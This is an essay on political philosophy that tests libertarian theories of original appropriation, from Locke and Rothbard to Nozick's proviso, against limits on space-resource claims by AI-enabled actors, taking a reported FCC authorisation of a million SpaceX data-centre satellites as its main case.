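# Justifying limits on resource claims by AI-enabled actors against libertarian objections

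## What is being claimed, by whom, and under what law

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the United States agency that licenses satellites, authorised the rocket company SpaceX to place up to one million data-centre satellites in Earth orbit. The satellites would run AI computations on solar power and send the results down. The decision raises, on a new scale, an old question in political philosophy about how anyone comes to own what nobody owned before. Advanced AI could let a few companies or states reach very large unowned resources, above all in space, long before others can. Governments could make binding rules to limit what these first arrivals take. Libertarians, who hold that people have strong rights over themselves and their property, tend to regard such rules as unjust because, in their view, the first arrival takes the resource from nobody, so nobody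 has grounds to complain.

From here on, an *AI-enabled actor* means a company, state or group whose lead in AI lets it reach and use resources that others cannot yet reach. SpaceX fits the term only in part, because its lead so far is in rockets and AI is mainly its reason for wanting the orbits. Others want them too. Google announced a project this year to explore AI infrastructure in space, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, and the FCC is reviewing other orbital data-centre proposals. A company whose AI could design and run its factories and launches might extend such a lead much further.

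### The authorisation of November 2026

Roughly 17,000 satellites operate in orbit today, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*. SpaceX's Starlink internet network alone has just over 11,000 satellites in space. At its full size of a million satellites, the company's new network, Starmind, would be nearly sixty times as large as everything now in service. Each satellite would span 70 to 75 metres when unfolded and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Together they would generate up to 250 gigawatts, about the output of 250 large nuclear reactors. In its application, which the FCC summarised in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX described the network as the first step towards a "Kardashev II-level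 civilization", meaning one that can harness the full power of its star.

The same application asked the FCC to exempt SpaceX from the usual deployment deadlines and from the surety bond, a sum that an operator forfeits if it fails to build. The FCC still set deadlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite in service by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If it misses them, the authorisation lapses. The first deadline is easy, since SpaceX told investors in May that it expects to begin deployment as early as 2028, as CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* noted. The last is harder because it requires another half a million satellites in two years.

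Amazon's satellite broadband business, Amazon Leo (2026), petitioned the FCC to deny the application, noting that the world launched a record 4,526 satellites in 2025 and that launching a million at that pace would take more than 220 years. The final stretch of the FCC's schedule requires about 55 times the 2025 rate, not counting replacements for satellites that wear out. Amazon's 220-year figure is useful for showing the scale of the task, but it is a poor forecast because it assumes a constant launch rate, which SpaceX is building its Starship rocket to increase.

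The satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society also filed petitions to deny. The objectors shared concerns about collisions, debris and failed disposal. The astronomers also worried about large, bright spacecraft being in view for more of the night, radio emissions, and waste heat that would blind infrared telescopes to faint objects. The FCC rejected the petitions. On astronomy, it accepted SpaceX's commitment to coordinate with the National Science Foundation. The society protested that the licence does not formally require this coordination, in a statement carried by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026).

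### Use, exclusive use and ownership

The FCC granted only part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). SpaceX asked to fly satellites in shells between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, and may use those between 500 and 1,002. Before flying any above 600 kilometres, it must file a final plan for avoiding debris. The radio permission covers only backup and emergency links, since the satellites will communicate with each other mainly by laser. SpaceX holds it on an unprotected, non-interference basis, which means it may not disrupt other licensed users and has no remedy if they disrupt its links. The licence runs for 15 years from the first working satellite.

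Use, exclusive use and ownership are easily confused. Someone with the *use* of a thing may use it but has no right to keep others away. *Exclusive use* adds that right, usually for a limited term or a particular purpose. *Ownership* lets the owner keep others out indefinitely, even when not using the thing, and sell it, lease it or leave it to heirs. SpaceX owns its satellites but has something close to bare use of the orbits, for a limited time and on condition that it builds.

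So on paper SpaceX has appropriated nothing. In practice, use and exclusive use are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because two satellites cannot safely occupy the same place. Amazon argued that every later operator would have to plan around SpaceX's shells, that rockets bound for other orbits would have fewer safe times to launch through them, and that SpaceX would become "the de facto gatekeeper to space". Amazon is a rival with its own constellation to protect, and it was objecting to the wider range of altitudes that SpaceX first requested. In its reply to the objectors, SpaceX (2026) committed to working with NASA to protect crewed spacecraft and launch windows, and maintained that the network could operate alongside existing and future activity in low orbit. Nobody has yet tested how much room a million satellites would leave. But by the mechanism Amazon describes,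 a large enough user keeps others out just by occupying the space, even without bad faith or legal title.

### Why space is the central case

On Earth, an AI company that wants land, electricity or chips buys them from a willing seller. A rule that limits the purchase restricts a voluntary exchange, which raises familiar questions about taxation and competition law. *Original appropriation*, which means making an unowned thing one's property, differs in kind because there is no seller. Nobody else agrees to it or is paid, but everyone else acquires a new duty to keep off.

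In *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, an essay for the libertarian magazine Reason, Rebecca Lowe points out that very little on Earth is still open to this kind of appropriation, apart from places such as the deep seabed beyond national waters. Almost everything on Earth has been owned at some time, she observes, and most of it has passed through long chains of transfer, many of which include a theft or a conquest. A defender of property has to explain why a title at the end of such a chain deserves respect. Resources in space have no such history, so the correct principle of first acquisition, whatever it is, could apply there from the beginning. This makes space an unusually clean test of the principle, and space also holds the most resources left to claim.

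The parts of space near enough to use are scarce, even if, as Lowe grants, space may well be infinite. Only a few sites around the Moon's south pole offer both sunlight for power and access to frozen water, which could supply drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. The United States plans a base there by 2032 at a cost of roughly $20 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?*, and China and Russia lead a rival project at the same pole, with 17 countries committed to it. States as well as companies therefore want the same few sites.

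### Locke's argument

Most libertarian thinking about first acquisition goes back to chapter V of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) by the English philosopher John Locke. Locke supposed that God had given the earth to humanity in common, and asked how one person could come to own part of it without everyone else's consent. He started from the premise that "every man has a property in his own person" and inferred that people own their labour. He argued that someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a wild field joins this labour to the thing, and since nobody else has a right to the labour, nobody else now has a right to the thing. Philosophers call this step *labour-mixing*. Locke added the condition that the labourer gains the thing at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others".

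That condition is the *Lockean proviso*, and philosophers have disputed its meaning ever since. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick read it as a ban on making others worse off. Locke's example was a man who takes a long drink from a river and does the next man no injury, because the whole river is left for him. Sunlight in orbit seems similarly plentiful, since a million satellites would intercept only a tiny fraction of it, but room in the most useful orbits seems more limited. Amazon singled out sun-synchronous orbits, which keep a constant angle to the Sun. SpaceX wants them for their near-continuous light, and others want them for disaster response and national security. Whether the proviso restricts Starmind therefore depends on which resource we think SpaceX is using up.

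Locke also held that a person may take only as much as they can use before it spoils, because "nothing was made by God for man to spoil or destroy", and that anything left to rot was never rightfully theirs. He allowed that money loosens this limit, since a farmer can sell a surplus for gold, which does not rot. American satellite regulation has a rough counterpart. The FCC uses deadlines and bonds to deter what it calls warehousing, where a firm holds orbital rights without intending to bear "the cost and risk of constructing, launching, and operating" satellites. Amazon Leo accused SpaceX of warehousing. It also noted that SpaceX had itself urged the FCC to set bonds high enough to deter speculative applications, in comments dated ten days before SpaceX sought its own exemption. The November deadlines address much of this concern, but a single working satellite in 2033 would still be enough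 to preserve a claim to a million satellites until 2035.

Modern writers have restated Locke's starting point without the theology. *Self-ownership* is the claim that each person has the same rights over their own body and labour that an owner has over a thing, so nobody may conscript them for the benefit of others. Libertarians broadly agree on this but disagree about natural resources. *Right-libertarianism* adds strong rights to appropriate them, with a weak proviso or none. *Left-libertarianism* holds that everyone has an egalitarian claim on them, so whoever takes a large part owes something to everyone else. A left-libertarian therefore has an obvious reason to limit claims in space. Right-libertarians are harder to persuade, so a justification they accepted would be more valuable.

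### The law in force

The basic text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have ratified, including all the major spacefaring powers. Article II rules out "national appropriation" of any part of space, the Moon included, whether the claim rests on a declaration of sovereignty, on using or occupying the place, or on anything else. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space and to enter every area of celestial bodies. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do there. Together, these articles are nearly the reverse of Locke's doctrine, because anyone may use space but no amount of use gives them ownership of it. The FCC therefore could not have given SpaceX ownership of an orbit.

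Lawyers dispute how far the ban reaches. Some have argued that individuals and companies may still stake claims because the text concerns *national* appropriation. Lowe reports in Reason that almost nobody accepts this. One good reason to reject it is that a company's title to lunar ground is worth little unless some state recognises and enforces it, and a state that did so would be exercising the territorial authority it gave up in 1967. The more serious disagreement is about what counts as appropriation. Some read the ban as stopping anyone from appropriating anything in space, while others think it covers only empty space and the celestial bodies themselves, so a company may own ice that it has dug out.

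The US Congress took the permissive side in 2015, with a law that entitles American citizens and companies to own and sell the resources they extract in space. The same law disclaims any American sovereignty over the bodies those resources come from. On this view, a company can own what it mines on the Moon without anyone owning the Moon, just as a fishing fleet owns the fish it catches on the high seas. The comparison is weaker for resources that, unlike fish, do not replenish themselves. If a company removes all the ice from a crater, others may still enter the crater but can no longer mine ice there.

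The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, declares the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" in Article 11. Under this doctrine, certain areas belong to humanity as a whole and states are to share the benefits from them. The same article bars any state, organisation or person from owning resources still in the ground, and the parties promise to set up an international regime for mining once mining becomes feasible. Few countries joined, and none of the major space powers did, so this worked-out alternative does not bind the states most likely to make large claims.

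Washington's own alternative is the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that NASA and the State Department launched with seven other founding nations in 2020. NASA announced that Vietnam became the 78th signatory in late October 2026. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations, where others should avoid interfering. Critics see this as a way to claim lunar resources against the spirit of the 1967 treaty. The 78 signatures show that the permissive reading of the treaty has wide support among governments, and over time such practice can shape how states understand a treaty. They are weaker evidence of what the law is now. China has not signed, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) pointed out that the principles apply only to governments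 and only to civil activities. They therefore place no duty on companies. They also leave open whether a safety zone that stays in place for decades is still a precaution or has become a border. Amazon's complaint about orbital shells similarly concerns exclusion by a party that holds no title.

### Five kinds of limit

A *limit on appropriation* is any binding rule that bans, delays, caps, charges for or divides claims to unowned resources. Most of these have already been used or proposed in space. Article II is a ban, but only on claims to territory. A delay makes a claimant wait until some condition is met. The FCC imposed a modest one when it barred SpaceX from orbits above 600 kilometres until the company files its final debris plan. A cap sets a maximum number of satellites, area or share of the whole. A division sets aside portions for particular parties in advance, as the International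 Telecommunication Union does when it reserves orbital slots for every country.

A charge lets claimants take as much as they are willing to pay for, and Lowe has proposed one for the Moon. Individuals and companies would compete for temporary plots by paying a kind of rent into a fund that would spend the money helping more people to compete. Claimants would keep all the profit from their use of the land, and those whose use met urgent human needs or avoided spoilage would get part of the rent back. Lowe took the rebates from Locke and the charge from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who held that people should keep what they produce but share the value of natural resources.

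Her plan matters here because she supports private property and wants billionaires to be free to explore space and own things there, yet she denies that arriving first should permanently settle who controls a place. But hers is one classical liberal's view, and a stricter right-libertarian can consistently reject it. They would want a reason based on premises they already hold, namely that people own themselves and may come to own unowned things, subject to any condition in the right theory of appropriation. The five kinds of limit also restrict claimants differently. A ban on claiming territory leaves SpaceX free to fly, while a charge would let it own an orbit outright but would take part of the gain. Which of these limits, if any, could a defender of property rights accept?

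## The case for first possession without limits

The strictest right-libertarians would reject nearly every limit on appropriation. In their view, whoever first puts an unowned thing to use owns it outright, however much they already have and however little remains for others. They argue that any other rule would let some people take what others have made, or give people rights to things they have never touched.

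### From owning oneself to owning land

Murray Rothbard, an American economist and one of the founders of modern libertarianism, gave the view its fullest defence in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982). Mises Daily's *A Crusoe Social Philosophy* reprints the central chapters. Rothbard begins with Robinson Crusoe alone on an island, who must turn what he finds there into food, tools and shelter if he is to live, and then adds other people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

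1. Either every person fully owns their own body, or one group of people owns another, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone else.
2. Ownership of one group by another cannot be a moral rule for all human beings, because it gives the two groups different rights.
3. If everyone owned a share of everyone else, nobody could act without everyone's approval, and humanity would die out.
4. So every person fully owns their own body, and with it their labour.
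5. Nobody controls a natural thing that nobody has used, so nobody owns it.
6. Whoever first transforms such a thing puts their labour into it, and anyone who then seized it would be seizing the product of that labour.
7. So the first person to transform an unowned thing owns it, and may keep it, sell it or give it away.

Rothbard calls this way of acquiring things *homesteading*. To support the sixth step, he describes a sculptor who has finished a statue. Hardly anyone thinks that a gang, or the whole world acting together, could justly take it. Yet the sculptor only reshaped existing clay. A farmer who clears wild land has reshaped the soil in the same way, so Rothbard sees no ground for respecting one title but not the other. On this reasoning, a company that mines an asteroid has as good a title as the sculptor.

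The fifth step is more doubtful than it looks. The philosopher George Mavrodes objected to Rothbard that the first step omits the possibility that nobody owns anybody, including themselves. Rothbard replied that ownership means control, so nobody in such a world could do anything. But people often control things they do not own. SpaceX, for example, will control where its satellites fly without owning an orbit. If people can control something without owning it, then the fact that nobody yet controls an asteroid does not settle what rights people have over it, and the first party to control it does not automatically become its owner.

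### Why a first arrival seems to wrong nobody

The philosopher Edward Feser reached a similar conclusion in 2005 without relying on labour. Vallentyne (2007) quotes the argument in *On Original Appropriation* to answer it. Suppose A takes a resource nobody owns.

1. A acts unjustly only if A wrongs some other person or group, B.
2. By taking the resource, A wrongs B only if B had a right to it.
3. Nobody had a right to the resource, because nobody owned it.
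4. So A wronged nobody, and the acquisition cannot have been unjust.

The economist Anthony de Jasay made much the same point in a passage that Mises Wire quotes with approval. He argued that anyone who objects to my taking a thing is claiming a right to exclude me from it, and that only an owner has that right.

Both arguments assume that the world started out unowned, but one could instead suppose, as Locke did, that it started out belonging to everyone. Eric Mack, another libertarian philosopher, defended the assumption in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012). He thought it reasonable to begin without belief in any natural right to the earth. He argued that we are far surer that killing or enslaving an innocent person wrongs them than that each of us is born with a share in raw materials. *Land-Locked*, an essay from the anarchist think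 tank C4SS, adds that if people become first owners only by working on things, humanity cannot be the first owner of the earth, because it has never collectively worked it.

Peter Vallentyne, a left-libertarian, grants that the world began unowned but still rejects Feser's argument. He points out that if a thing is unowned, everyone is free to use it and nobody may keep the others away. Suppose that A waters a wild tree and leaves, B comes by and picks some apples, and A returns and drives B off. If A owns the tree, A is only enforcing a right. Otherwise A wrongs B, who was free to pick the apples without owning the tree. We therefore need to know whether watering the tree made A its owner, and we can't settle that by pointing out that the tree was unowned before. The rule might be that staking a claim suffices, or that it suffices only when the claimant leaves enough for others. Both rules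 are moral views about when people lose a freedom they had, and both need a defence. Vallentyne's reply succeeds against Feser's argument but, as he acknowledges, does not show that the strict view is false.

Feser is also less strict than he appears from this argument. In First Things' *Self-ownership and Natural Rights*, he endorses Mack's condition that owners must not use their property in ways that nullify other people's power to act in the world. This condition restricts how owners use their property but not how they first acquire it.

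The philosopher Jan Narveson tried to supply the defence that Vallentyne asks for. In *Jan Narveson's Comment on Peter Vallentyne*, Narveson (2013) argues that someone who takes a thing from its natural state deprives nobody of any liberty. He understands liberty as freedom from aggression, meaning that nobody attacks your body or seizes what you have. A latecomer who finds the thing taken has suffered neither. Two people cannot both fully possess the same thing, so somebody must go without it, and no rule could give everybody the right to acquire it. The latecomer had at most a chance of being first. Since the latecomer has lost no right, Narveson concludes that no compensation is owed and no proviso is needed.

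*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, published in the journal Libertarian Papers, defends Narveson against the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen had observed that a swimmer in an untouched pond needs other people not to interfere, but does not need to own the water. The article answers that the first swimmer has, in effect, claimed the pond. It compares the pond to a cinema seat or a laundromat washing machine, where a later arrival may be disappointed but has no complaint. These examples seem to help Cohen more than Narveson. The seat is free again when the film ends, and the machine within the hour. Both also belong to someone who lets customers use them on those terms. At most, the examples show that arriving first can earn temporary exclusive use, which is much less than ownership.

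The same article concedes in a footnote that the view has a weak point. If one of two people in a desert appropriates the only pond, the other may die, though the article treats such a case as unlikely in the real world. It may be less unlikely on the Moon, where a company that held all the ice within reach of a settlement near the south pole would be in nearly the pond owner's position towards the residents. People on Earth can live without lunar ice, so the example supports a limit on claims to protect settlers more clearly than it supports a share for everyone.

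In one place, *Jan Narveson's Response to "Mack on Locke on Property"* (2013), Narveson stops short of endorsing first possession without limits. He welcomes Mack's reading of Locke, on which nobody may acquire a thing if that would leave others worse off than they would be with no property at all. He rejects the further demand that others get as good a portion as the first arrivals. The limit he accepts is very weak, since nearly everyone alive is better off than they would be without property.

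### Zitelmann's case for property in space

Rainer Zitelmann, a German historian who writes in defence of capitalism, applied this outlook to space in Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon Without Real Property Rights* (2026). He argues more from consequences than from natural rights. He asks readers to imagine founding an asteroid-mining company that struggles to find investors because similar ventures have failed. Its first probes reach asteroids of little value. Eventually one succeeds, and the company brings platinum-group metals back to Earth. Then a group of countries sues for a share of the profits under the Moon Agreement, on behalf of "people who have never had anything to do with asteroid mining". Zitelmann argues that if they won, nobody would ever invest in such a company again.

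He concedes that they would probably lose, since only 18 countries have ratified that agreement. The story is therefore a warning about what a common-heritage regime could do, not a description of the risk miners face now. It also conflates two complaints. The first is Rothbard's point that the countries have no moral claim on the metal. The second is that they make their demand after the investors have taken all the risk. Announcing a charge in advance would answer only the second complaint.

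Zitelmann's other thought experiment is set on Mars in 2075, where several thousand settlers and many more robots are building homes and a hospital on land that nobody may own. The settlers try to set up a land registry, but lawyers keep stopping them by citing the Outer Space Treaty. Zitelmann compares their economy to North Korea's. But he notes that people in China and Vietnam can buy rights to use land for 50 to 99 years and resell them, and that Singapore grants such rights for 99 years. None of these three countries is as poor as North Korea, so his comparison supports secure, tradable rights to use land much more strongly than it supports permanent ownership.

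Zitelmann cites Alan Wasser and Douglas Jobes, who argue that a state would not breach Article II just by upholding a private claim. They distinguish *conferring* a title, which would be appropriation, from *recognising* one that settlers have established for themselves. They point out that if a dozen countries recognised the same settlement's claims, it would be odd to accuse them all of annexing the land. This is a fair point about recognition, but it helps less once somebody contests the claim and a state has to keep a rival crew off the land.

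### How much an act of labour acquires

Even if labour creates ownership, it is unclear how far that ownership extends. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, so that its molecules spread evenly through the water, comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. Clearly the juice is wasted, so mixing what one owns with what one does not own is not always a way to gain. Philosophy Now's *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* takes Nozick's lesson to be that labourers should own the value they add, not the whole resulting thing. On that reading, a miner would own whatever the mining contributed to the platinum, and someone else might still have a claim to the rest. Horn (1984), in *Libertarianism and Private Property in Land*, concluded that Rothbard's labour-mixing standard is too vague to settle who owns land.

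Rothbard held that first possession extends only to land the claimant puts to use. He mocked what he called the "Columbus complex", the idea that the discoverer of an empty continent could own all of it by declaring it his. Had America been uninhabited, Columbus would have owned only the small part he used, and the rest would have stayed open to later homesteaders. If Crusoe tried to drive Friday off an unused stretch of the island, Crusoe would be the aggressor. The discoverer also couldn't claim the continent by walking its edge or hiring others to walk it, because that would earn him only the boundary line.

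In his writing on pollution, Rothbard set the size of a claim at the smallest amount of a resource that can be put to practical use, and left judges or arbitrators who know the industry to determine that amount. It might be the whole of a small asteroid, or the pit, plant and road of a mine on the Moon. He also held that an airport built among empty fields earns a right to keep making the same amount of noise after houses appear nearby. By that reasoning, a satellite operator would earn a right to keep flying its existing paths, but no right to the empty space between them.

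Some libertarians require less of a claimant than Rothbard does. Linda and Morris Tannehill, in *The Market for Liberty* (1970), thought that fencing land or prominently staking it out should be enough to own it. They doubted that anyone could say what kind of labour counts, and gave the example of a man who digs a hole and fills it in again. *Property the Indispensable Framework for Peace Progress Prosperity* (2006), an essay on the website of the libertarian writer Tom Palmer, points out that Locke treated labour as sufficient for ownership and never as necessary. The economist Israel Kirzner gave ownership to whoever discovers that a thing is available and valuable and takes possession of it. Each of these rules would let an actor with good telescopes and many small probes claim far more than Rothbard would allow.

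Rothbard's own limit rested partly on the fact that people tire and there are only so many of them. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he assumed "a limited labor supply", so land beyond what people could work would stay unowned until somebody used it. Self-replicating machines, which would build copies of themselves from the material they mine, would remove that limit on labor. If one such machine landed on an asteroid and the number doubled every year, there would be more than a million after 20 years and more than a billion after 30.

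Under Rothbard's theory, the owner of the machines should not gain title to an asteroid if the machines only land, take a sample and plant a beacon, because drilling a hole transforms only the hole. But machines that copy themselves have to dig up, refine and reshape their surroundings, and that kind of work does earn title. His test therefore rules out claims based on token visits but does nothing to slow a real industrial expansion. It may even speed one up, because an actor who fears rivals would have a reason to process each asteroid as early as possible, whether or not they needed it, to secure title.

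Rothbard would probably have counted a machine's work as its owner's, since he treats an axe or a net as an extension of its owner's labour. *Land-Locked* speaks of homesteading through "personal labor", and taken literally, that phrase would mean a machine left to itself earned its owner nothing. But on that reading, a fisherman would not own the fish that swam into his net overnight. Rothbard also holds that workers whom a merchant hires to float logs down a river earn their wages and get no share in the logs. That case is an imperfect parallel, because the merchant already owned the logs, whereas nobody owns the asteroid. Still, when Rothbard rejects the hired boundary-walkers, he objects to the boundary, not the hiring.

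This fits badly with Rothbard's reason for caring about labour. He writes of people stamping their personality and energy on the land, with an idea directing the effort behind everything they produce. That describes a farmer's field much better than an asteroid the owner has never heard of, which a thirtieth-generation machine picked out and processed under the direction of an AI system. The owner did build or buy the first machine, and deserves something for it. Whether that single act gives the owner a claim to a billion asteroids is close to Nozick's question of whether someone who pours their tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea.

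### Duties that nobody agreed to

A different objection applies even to a modest miner who claims a single asteroid. Appropriation obliges everyone else to keep off, though they never agreed to it. A farmer's fence on Earth mostly affects the neighbours, but a title to an asteroid would bind eight billion people and everyone born later.

The objection was already made in the seventeenth century by the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that, because people are naturally equal, one person cannot reduce the rights of others merely by seizing a thing, unless they consent. Immanuel Kant agreed that one person's will cannot bind everybody else, but thought a system of public law could bind them where universal consent cannot. Sage (2024), in *Original Acquisition and Unilateralism*, notes that many legal theorists find original acquisition problematic because of this objection. Sazonov (2024),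 in *The Entrepreneurial Theory of Ownership*, lists the imposition of duties among the main reasons why most contemporary philosophers reject theories that derive ownership from first acquisition. His estimate that most reject them carries some weight because he defends such a theory himself.

The objection concerns authority between people, so it would arise whether or not anyone owned the earth at the start. The libertarian philosopher Bas van der Vossen makes this point and then gives the most careful reply to the objection. In *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, he argues that people change one another's duties without consent all the time, and usually nobody minds. He separates three ways of doing it.

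- In *duty-alteration*, I change a fact to which an existing duty applies. If I grow my hair, you acquire a duty not to touch it, but only because you already had a duty not to touch me.
- In *duty-activation*, I revive a duty that I had waived, as when I withdraw my permission for you to touch me.
- In *duty-creation*, I bring a wholly new duty into being just by willing it, as if I could oblige you to meet me for coffee tomorrow.

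Only the last treats other people as subjects under my rule, and van der Vossen agrees that no equal has such a power. He argues that appropriation is a case of the first. The objectors picture it as P → D, meaning that if A performs the appropriating act P, a new duty D falls on B. He replaces this with a duty B has had all along, written D(O/P), to respect A's ownership of an object O on condition that A appropriates it. A's act only satisfies the condition. Labour needs no magical power on this account, since it matters only as a way of meeting the condition, much as growing hair does.

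One could describe almost any power this way. A would-be king, for example, might announce that everyone has always had a duty to obey whoever first claims the throne. Van der Vossen recognizes this problem, so he defends the conditional right by arguing that everyone has strong interests in being able to acquire property, both to carry out their own projects and to live in a prosperous society. If acquisition required universal consent, it would take forever, and if it required a legitimate state, people in failed states would have no valid claim to their own crops. He adds that the would-be king's rule fails because, unlike ownership, kingship cannot be held by everyone at once.

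This is a good reply, but it conflicts with the strict view. If the right to appropriate rests on everyone's interest in being able to own things, nobody can use it to shut others out of ownership altogether. Van der Vossen accepts this and makes a version of Locke's "enough, and as good" proviso a condition of the right. The condition could be mild, since he allows that people might satisfy their interests by trade or paid work when nothing unowned is left, but it is still a limit. A libertarian therefore cannot consistently use his argument to explain how one person may bind everyone else while insisting that first possession has no limits.

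The Kantian alternative is even less favorable to a company with a claim in space. Van der Vossen observes that a state's laws can unite only the wills of its own citizens. If he is right, a Kantian should conclude that the American law of 2015 cannot by itself oblige a Chinese or Nigerian company to respect an American miner's title. Only an arrangement that included the foreign company could do that.

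### Limits the strict view already contains

Even someone who rejects every proviso has to say what counts as taking possession. Rothbard's answer still limits acquisition, because an actor cannot acquire anything by announcing a claim, and cannot acquire more than it has put to use.

Rothbard held that governments, like explorers, cannot gain land by announcing that they own it. He imagined a king of Ruritania who sees a libertarian revolution coming, divides the whole country between himself and eleven relatives as private estates, and then dissolves his government. Rothbard thought the rebels should refuse to honour those titles, because nobody gains a natural right to land from an "arbitrary say-so". Unlike Mars, the king's land already had rightful owners, but the principle applies to unowned land too. A government that handed out Martian territory by decree, or a company that registered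 ten thousand asteroids from a desk, would not give anyone else a reason to keep away.

Rothbard's requirement of actual use would restrict some current claims. Under homesteading, SpaceX's first satellite would entitle it to that satellite's path but would not reserve paths for a million. Rothbard would have rejected the FCC's authority to issue licenses, but his principle gives SpaceX less than the FCC did. It would support a lunar safety zone only as far as the ground its operator had worked, or as far as an intruder would endanger the people and equipment there. A registry that refused title to unworked sites would place a binding limit on appropriation, and a follower of Rothbard could not call that limit unjust, whatever they thought of the body that ran the registry. A follower of the Tannehills could call it unjust if the claimant had fenced the site.

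Applying these limits would take judgement, as Narveson accepts. *Property and Rights* (2010) defends first acquisition while pointing to the many difficulties of applying it. The limits would restrain actors who can reach far more than they can work, as everyone could for most of history. But an AI-enabled actor whose machines worked all the useful sites would satisfy both limits and could keep every site.

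## Nozick's proviso and later libertarian versions

Most libertarians would not let such an actor keep every site regardless of the effect on other people. Werner notes in *Self-ownership and non-culpable proviso violations* that most of them, left and right, accept some version of the Lockean proviso as a limit on what a person may acquire. Nozick's version is the best known and one of the mildest, and a claim to every asteroid could well satisfy it. But his examples imply stricter limits than his general statement does, and other libertarians have since proposed stronger conditions.

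### The condition and its two forms

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) held that people are entitled to whatever they justly acquired from nature or justly received from someone entitled to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never specified which acts create a title in the first place, though he did specify a condition under which they fail to create one.

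Suppose a company takes the last reachable ice on the Moon. Other people lose the free use of that ice and the chance to improve their lives by acquiring it themselves. Under what Nozick called the stringent requirement, the company must not leave people worse off through either loss, though some other benefit may make up for the lost chance. Under his weaker requirement, only the loss of free use counts.

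Nozick described an argument that the stringent requirement would abolish property altogether. If people acquire land one after another, from A to Y, and nothing worth having remains for Z, then Y's acquisition was impermissible because it ended Z's chance to acquire any. But then X, who came just before Y, took the last piece that anyone could permissibly take, and so wronged Y in the same way. This reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to A, so no one owns anything. Under the weaker requirement, the argument fails at the first step, because Z may still have things to use freely even with nothing left to acquire.

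Nozick therefore adopted a condition close to the weaker one. Someone who takes an unowned thing does not gain a permanent, inheritable property right in it if the people "no longer at liberty to use the thing" are left worse off. Someone who would otherwise breach this condition may still take the thing if they compensate those people enough to cancel the harm. Taking a grain of sand from Coney Island harms nobody, because plenty of sand remains. The condition does not protect anyone's chance to acquire things, or a seller from a new competitor.

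Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, showed that the permission to compensate matters more than Nozick noticed. Without this permission, the weaker requirement would forbid people to turn all the common land into private property if anyone ended up with none, because the landless would lose the free use of it. If compensation is allowed, owners may take everything as long as the landless get something worth at least as much. The same permission saves the stringent requirement from the alphabet argument. If Y may compensate Z for the lost chance to acquire something, Y's acquisition was permissible, and the argument no longer rules out X's. A libertarian can therefore protect people's chances to acquire things without abolishing property.

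Nozick thought that a system of private property compensates the people who find nothing left to claim. Owners put resources to productive use, for example, and someone with an unpopular opinion can look for another employer. He cited these benefits only to show that nobody ends up worse off, and denied that he was defending whatever makes society richest. His case for property still rests, as Cohen observes, on facts about how people without property fare in a market, and advanced AI could change those facts.

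### Waterholes, drugs and remote discoveries

Nozick's most famous example is a desert with a single waterhole. Nobody may appropriate it and charge whatever they like. The same restriction applies to someone who innocently owns one of several waterholes when all the others dry up, unless theirs survived because of special precautions they took. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

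On Nozick's theory, the owner of a waterhole never had a right to let travellers die of thirst, because the condition on acquiring the waterhole still applies to owning it. He therefore did not think of such cases as emergencies in which society overrides the owner's rights. A rule that forced the owner to sell water at a tolerable price would take nothing that belonged to them. This bears on the libertarian complaint that every limit on property is a taking.

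Nozick cites a similar case from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, in which a traveller reaches the only water in the desert several miles ahead of others and takes it all. An AI-enabled actor that claims an asteroid is in much the same position, since others would have reached it too and the actor has it because it was faster. But the other travellers need the water to survive, and most people don't need the asteroid for that.

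Nozick contrasted the waterhole with a medical researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals and sells it only on harsh terms. Patients may die without the drug, but the researcher has not deprived them of anything, since anyone can still get the chemicals. Someone who bought the researcher's whole supply would not breach the proviso either. An owner who controls all of something people need to survive therefore breaches the proviso only if the owner left others worse off by taking something from the common stock. By this reasoning, an AI company could keep a drug or a reactor that its systems invented from abundant materials, however badly others wanted it, but its claim to a field of lunar ice would have to satisfy the proviso.

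Nozick placed a third case between these two. Someone finds a new substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it cures a disease, and takes all of it. At first nobody is worse off, because nobody else would have found it, but as the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have. Nozick suggested that this might limit the finder's title, for instance by restricting the right to bequeath the substance. He thought patents should expire for a similar reason, after roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken.

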